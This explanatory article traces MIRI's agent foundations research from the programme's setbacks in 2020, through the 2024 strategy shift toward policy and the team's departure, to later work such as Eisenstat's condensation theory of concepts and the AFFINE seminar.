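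In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress on the engineering programme but disappointing concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. The work was also going too slowly, given how soon he thought advanced AI might arrive. Some of the programme's staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the programme and others moved on to new experiments.

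Agent foundations research continued, although this is easy to misread as its end. A LessWrong user who asked *What are some alternative approaches to agent foundations* wrote that MIRI had apparently given up on its main approach to understanding agency. A MIRI staff member replied that MIRI was scaling back the 2017 programme and was still working on agent foundations and embedded agency. The user then explained that they had meant "agent foundations" broadly, as any research into what agency is. The remark was fair in that sense, because the engineering programme had been MIRI's favoured route to understanding agency, but MIRI had not given up on the 2014 agenda or the work that grew out of it.

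The December 2020 update supports the staff member's claim. In it, MIRI highlighted Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel about how to reason when all of your hypotheses might be false. Both belong to the embedded agency tradition. Demski also listed four write-ups from that year, including a new argument against causal decision theory.

However, agent foundations did not regain its former place at MIRI. MIRI's leaders were looking for a new plan, and in 2021 and 2022 they gave both older programmes what MIRI called "smaller-scale support". MIRI made no effort to expand the agent foundations team, which stayed the same size.

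A staff member explained in an online discussion that MIRI would make sure any alignment idea with even "a tiny scrap of hope" had enough funding. It would commit the whole organisation only to an idea with significant hope, and it knew of none. The staff member added that MIRI's own researchers could follow the lines they believed in, but the leadership did not want to commit heavily to any of them.

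### The January 2024 strategy

In October 2023 Bourgon replaced Soares as chief executive. Soares became president and stayed on the board, which Bourgon did not join, according to *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team*. In January 2024 Bourgon published a new strategy that put policy and communications ahead of research.

Bourgon started from the view that AI smarter than people might be only years away and would very likely cause human extinction if developers rushed ahead. He thought researchers, including those at MIRI, understood far too little about how to align such a system and had not made much progress relative to what was needed. MIRI thought most of the field was doing work that missed the central difficulties.

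MIRI already held this position in 2021 and 2022, but it still had more hope in a technical solution than in governments, because an international agreement to stop AI development seemed hard to reach and enforce. Two things changed in 2023. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some people at MIRI had expected, which made it more plausible that developers could build a world-destroying system with few or no further advances in algorithms. The public also took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide halt to large training runs was the most visited page on *TIME* magazine's website for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer,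 opened by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

MIRI therefore made an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI its main objective. Public communication would support this, and research came third, since Bourgon doubted that alignment research would succeed in time unless policy gave it longer. He wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of looked worse. This argument for giving research a lower priority didn't depend on agent foundations being bad research.

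In autumn 2023, a poll of most of MIRI's researchers found a median estimate of 9 years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. One answer of 52 years raised the mean to 14.6 years, but a majority said less than ten. Open Philanthropy's advisers had considered the agenda especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. The median estimate, about 2032, fell within that period, and GPT-4 had made deep learning look like a more likely route.

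Soares and Yudkowsky went further than Bourgon. According to a footnote in the strategy post, both believed humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They thought people should first find ways to enhance human minds, for example by running them on computers, and leave alignment to the resulting smarter people. This was a serious problem for the agent foundations team, which the two men sponsored.

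Another footnote, headed only "Lisa comments", contains a dissent. The author is almost certainly Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, whom Bourgon thanks by her full name in the first note. She agreed that MIRI could contribute to policy in the short term, but thought research was its greater strength over the medium to long term. She wanted more staff for experimental work, and she wanted technical arguments aimed at regulators, government science advisers and decision-makers in AI companies. Over the next one to three years, she expected influencing those companies and building a scientific consensus to achieve more than regulation. She saw a use for MIRI's experience in agent foundations as a source of theoretical frameworks for safety standards, but did not argue for continuing the programme in its existing form.

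Bourgon nevertheless wrote that MIRI was "continuing our alignment research programs" and expanding the research team, partly to communicate its results better and partly to explore new ideas. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) said that MIRI was still supporting various technical research programmes. Less than three months later, MIRI parted with the agent foundations team.

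## The 2024 closure, the dispute over it and what followed

### Two accounts of the ending

MIRI announced in its June 2024 newsletter that the agent foundations team, "including Scott Garrabrant and others", would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. It said that AI had advanced rapidly, that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would produce significant results in time, and that both had turned to other priorities.

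MIRI's senior leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which an established charity receives donations and handles administration for a project that isn't itself a charity. Like AI Impacts, another research group that MIRI sponsored, the team would then have relied on donations made specifically for it. The leaders decided instead that parting ways "made the most sense". MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" and wished the researchers well.

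Abram Demski put it more bluntly in August, writing that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of its change of strategy and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month (Demski, *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, 2024). He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the decision process, and later on applying for grants and jobs. The team's future was therefore probably already in doubt in April, when MIRI told its readers it was still supporting various technical research programmes.

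The two accounts agree on the main facts, but "independent researcher" sounds more comfortable than Demski's situation was. He had no grant yet and had set up a page on Patreon, where supporters pay a monthly sum. One reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at his highest tier to earn a salary.

Demski also wrote that MIRI's secrecy had left him somewhat burned out. He said there was always an idea at MIRI that "something would happen" if the researchers came up with a good enough result, but he never knew what. He accepted that some research should stay secret, mainly work on dangerous AI capabilities. But he thought secrecy had slowed his field significantly, because researchers who don't publish get less feedback.

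Soares had argued nearly the opposite in 2018, when he defended the policy partly as a way to speed up research. Demski was giving his own impression, and he did not blame the closure on secrecy. If he was right, though, MIRI's policy contributed to the slow progress that made Soares and Yudkowsky lose hope.

### Money, fit and lost hope

A shortage of money does little to explain the closure. In a funding update late in 2024, MIRI (2024) expected to end the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. It projected spending of $5.6 million for 2024, close to the bottom of its range for the previous five years. For 2025 it expected to spend between $6.5 million and $7 million, because it was hiring in other areas, namely communications and policy research.

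Money may still have mattered a little. Earlier in 2024, MIRI had expected its reserves to fall below two years of spending, the minimum it aims for, but lower costs and a good year on the stock market prevented this. MIRI also didn't know how many of the donors who had paid for alignment research would pay for advocacy. This worry was reasonable, as its next fundraiser, the first in six years, raised just over $1.8 million against a $6 million target, though it secured all the matching funds on offer. But a sponsored group with its own donors would have put little strain on MIRI's reserves, and MIRI turned down that option too.

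Poor fit is a better explanation, and even some people who valued the research accepted it. In the LessWrong discussion of MIRI's newsletter, one user wrote that they had first thought the decision "a really bad move" and drafted an open letter against it. They thought the research might prove critical and wanted it to be ready for a period when AI systems could help with it. After talking to the team, they changed their mind and didn't publish the letter, because a separate organisation would let the team raise money, control its budget and choose its problems, instead of being "crammed into an org which was not hopeful about their work". The user was already helping to look for a fiscal sponsor, but the team had not yet settled on a leadership structure or an agenda.

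Another user thought the split could help both sides, because MIRI could take more controversial positions without tying the research to them, and the researchers could approach funders who disagreed with MIRI's politics. These are good arguments for the split, but weaker ones for making it before the researchers had an organisation to go to or, in Demski's case, an income.

The main objection was that a pause in AI development only buys time, which somebody has to use. The user who raised it agreed that the research no longer suited an organisation campaigning for a pause, but asked why MIRI wouldn't sponsor research on problems it thought people needed to solve. The user made the same point about the hope that a future generation of smarter people would solve alignment, since those people would benefit from as much earlier work as possible.

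A MIRI staff member replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. The writer was almost certainly Rob Bensinger, who works on MIRI's communications, since another user later called him "Rob". He said MIRI's leaders "didn't have enough aggregate hope" in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it, although he personally thought it was good that the research existed. He added that MIRI was open to projects that would be valuable only if a pause happened, provided they were promising and either suited MIRI or were unlikely to happen elsewhere.

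In his reply, Bensinger accepts the general point about using a pause and rejects only this programme. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because the reason given in the newsletter for losing hope was a lack of time, and a successful pause would provide time. The decision makes more sense if MIRI's leaders thought a pause was unlikely, as Bourgon did, or thought that people at their current level of intelligence shouldn't attempt alignment at all, as Soares and Yudkowsky did. Neither belief is much of a reason to refuse to host a group that raises its own money, so poor fit probably mattered more for that part of the decision.

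The discussion then moved to whether MIRI should do more for technical research in general. One user argued that the goal should be to maximise the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of progress on alignment, so a year's delay with no useful research would be worth nothing. The user conceded that working only on a pause could make sense if the pause was nearly complete and had no end date, but saw no clear way to get one. MIRI was seeking a halt of roughly that kind. Another user suggested that, from MIRI's point of view, explaining the problem to policymakers might lead to more alignment research than further debate with technical people would.

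### Where the researchers went

By May 2026, Garrabrant, Demski and Benson-Tilsen were no longer on MIRI's *Team* page, which still listed Sam Eisenstat and Benya Fallenstein under "Research". Their listing is probably not an oversight, because the page also includes people who joined in 2024 or later. Neither Eisenstat nor Fallenstein appears in the 2024 announcement, so it is unclear whether either belonged to the team that left. It is also unclear what Fallenstein now works on. Jessica Taylor had left MIRI years before the closure.

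Soares remained MIRI's president and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. The book, published in September 2025, argues against building AI smarter than people. It is an example of the other priorities MIRI mentioned in its announcement.

Demski kept working on agent foundations. Several people had told him to, including some at MIRI, which suggests that not everyone there shared the doubts about his research. His main subject is still tiling agents, which he also describes as the question of when one intelligence can trust another. He divides it into two cases: an AI system deciding whether to trust another AI system, such as its own successor, and people deciding whether to trust an AI system.

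A reader asked Demski whether "tiling" just meant accurate copying. He answered that only some properties have to survive, so a system could keep whatever makes it safe and change everything else. The hard part is trusting something at least as intelligent as yourself, because you can't predict in detail what it will do and have to rely on general principles, such as an understanding of its goals.

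Demski's current approach builds on logical induction. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile on the site of MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, he uses two logical inductors (reasoners that follow the 2016 method) to study when one should trust the other. One represents the progress of human science and philosophy, and the other the progress of AI. The profile also describes a more speculative project, in which Demski guesses what advice the theory would eventually give AI engineers and turns the guesses into ideas for experiments on present-day systems.

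Demski did find some funding. In January 2026 he published *Understanding Trust* (Demski, 2026), an update on how he had used his 2025 funding. He did so mainly because Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, had asked him for an update.

### Eisenstat's theory of concepts

In 2025, Eisenstat published condensation, a mathematical theory of concepts. It gives conditions under which two reasoners who organise the same information well must end up with matching concepts. This bears on the 2014 agenda's problem of how to identify "diamond" in a machine's model of the world.

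Condensation rewards a record that makes questions easy to answer, while ordinary compression makes the whole record as short as possible. A birdwatcher whose visitors are mostly starlings can shorten the record by naming the bird only when it is something else. But the shortest possible record usually has to be decoded in full before anyone can look up a single visit.

Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains the theory with an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions from a known list, and a clerk fetches every notebook labelled with any of those questions. The only cost is the amount of text fetched. Suppose one question is about fluid mechanics and the other about population dynamics. Both need the same ten pages on differential equations, each needs another five pages of its own, and nothing can be written more briefly. The number of pages fetched depends on how the notebooks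 are arranged:

| Arrangement | One question | Both questions |
|---|---|---|
| One notebook containing everything | 20 | 20 |
| A complete notebook for each question | 15 | 30 |
| One shared notebook and two short ones | 15 | 20 |

The third arrangement is best in every case. It also makes differential equations a separate concept, although nobody asked about them. The clerk always fetches the shared notebook along with a short one, so the short notebooks can use terms that only the shared one explains.

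Eisenstat's paper replaces the answers and notebooks with random variables, and the page counts with entropy, which measures how much information a variable contains on average. An arrangement's score for a set of questions is the total information in the notebooks the clerk would fetch, counting for each notebook only what is not already in the more widely shared notebooks above it. The score can never be lower than the entropy of the answers. If it equals that minimum for every set of questions, the arrangement is a perfect condensation.

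The main result concerns two people who each find a perfect condensation of the same questions. The contents of any of either person's notebooks, together with the more widely shared notebooks above it, can be worked out from the other's matching notebooks. In the example, the two people might write in different languages, but each could reconstruct the other's notebook on differential equations. When the condensations are only nearly perfect, a more general theorem limits how far they can differ, allowing for information that has ended up in neighbouring notebooks.

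Perfect condensation is rare because any single answer must be enough to work out the contents of every notebook that contributes to it (Gillen and Chiang, 2026, *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*). The differential equations meet this requirement because both subjects use them in full, but a series of tosses of a coin with an unknown bias does not, because nobody can work out the bias from one toss.

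Gillen and Chiang also tried the theory on 36 points in a plane, arranged in four clusters that form two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones uses no more information than necessary if you want all 36 points, but far too much for most smaller sets. A model with separate variables for the centres of the clusters and groups does much better on most of those smaller sets. It isn't perfect, because one point shows only approximately where its cluster's centre is.

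*Research directions in condensation*, a 2026 research agenda that appears to be Eisenstat's own, loosens the requirement that a hidden variable be recoverable from one observation. It is enough for a large enough number of the relevant observations to nearly determine the variable. In the agenda's example, someone draws dice with different biases from a bag and rolls each of them many times, and each observation is the sum of two rolls of different dice. One sum reveals little about the bias of either die, but many sums reveal a lot. Any two models that meet the looser standard still match to a useful degree, since a small set of variables in one nearly determines each variable in the other.

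The dice example is artificial, and finding better ones is part of the agenda. Pictures may be a problem because a model of a scene might have one variable for the rough position and shape of a tree and others for its branches. If the branches are not much smaller than the tree, it is hard to infer the tree variable without also measuring the branches, and the concepts no longer separate cleanly. The agenda gives reasons to expect that many natural scenes won't meet even the looser standard.

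Demski thinks condensation might help people understand neural networks. Researchers could treat the activity inside a network as the answers and look for the notebooks that organise it best. But he lists serious limits. Some data has no condensation that is even approximately perfect. The theory also leaves out how much computation it takes to work anything out from the notebooks, which matters a lot for real machines. And it depends on visitors asking several questions at once, because otherwise the best arrangement would be a separate notebook for each answer. Demski finds this assumption hard to justify except by the results it leads to.

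Like logical induction at the same stage, condensation has a clear definition and a strong theorem, but nobody has yet shown that it works on a real AI system. Its development shows that research in the tradition of the 2014 agenda was still producing new mathematics after the team left MIRI.

### AFFINE and help from AI systems

The closest thing to a successor institution is AFFINE, a network Mateusz Bagiński created for slow, theoretical work on alignment. MATS lists Demski as a research scientist at AFFINE. However, AFFINE did not re-form the old team. The mentors at its first seminar included Demski and Vanessa Kosoy, who co-developed infra-Bayesianism, but only Demski had been on MIRI's later agent foundations staff.

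The seminar ran from 28 April to 28 May 2026 in Hostačov, near Prague, and AFFINE paid for accommodation and food. The organisers told the thirty participants not to work on anything they could make significant progress on within a month, because they thought short deadlines push newcomers towards easier and less important problems. Participants spent much of the time teaching one another because there were too few good mentors. They rated the seminar highly, but the ratings can't show whether it will lead to better research, and AFFINE played them down.

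Manifund records one donation of $10,000 to AFFINE's event-preparation project. AFFINE must have had other money, because a month's food and lodging for 30 people would cost much more. The project was meant to let Bagiński and two colleagues from the research group Orthogonal plan future events and write a better case for funding. According to Manifund's *AFFINE Event Prep*, they eventually want to build a hub that creates and supports several research organisations. The hub would be similar to the umbrella organisation that LessWrong users suggested for the MIRI team in 2024. In the shorter term, AFFINE plans another seminar, possibly before the end of 2026, and a fellowship for longer projects.

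AI systems have also started to help with this kind of research. AFFINE's 2026 account of the seminar quotes Demski as saying that Anthropic's Claude 4.8 was "over some sort of tipping point" for him, because he could now keep making progress with it. The organisers thought Anthropic's Fable was much better still for technical mathematics. This gives some support to the LessWrong user who had wanted the research kept ready for a time when AI could speed it up.

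The organisers expect AI's help to be uneven. AI systems are improving fastest on well-specified problems whose answers are easy to check, such as proving a theorem that someone has already stated. Much of agent foundations consists of finding the right definitions, and people who couldn't do that work themselves find it hard to judge. AFFINE therefore expects progress to depend increasingly on the small number of people who understand the problem well enough to ask the right questions.
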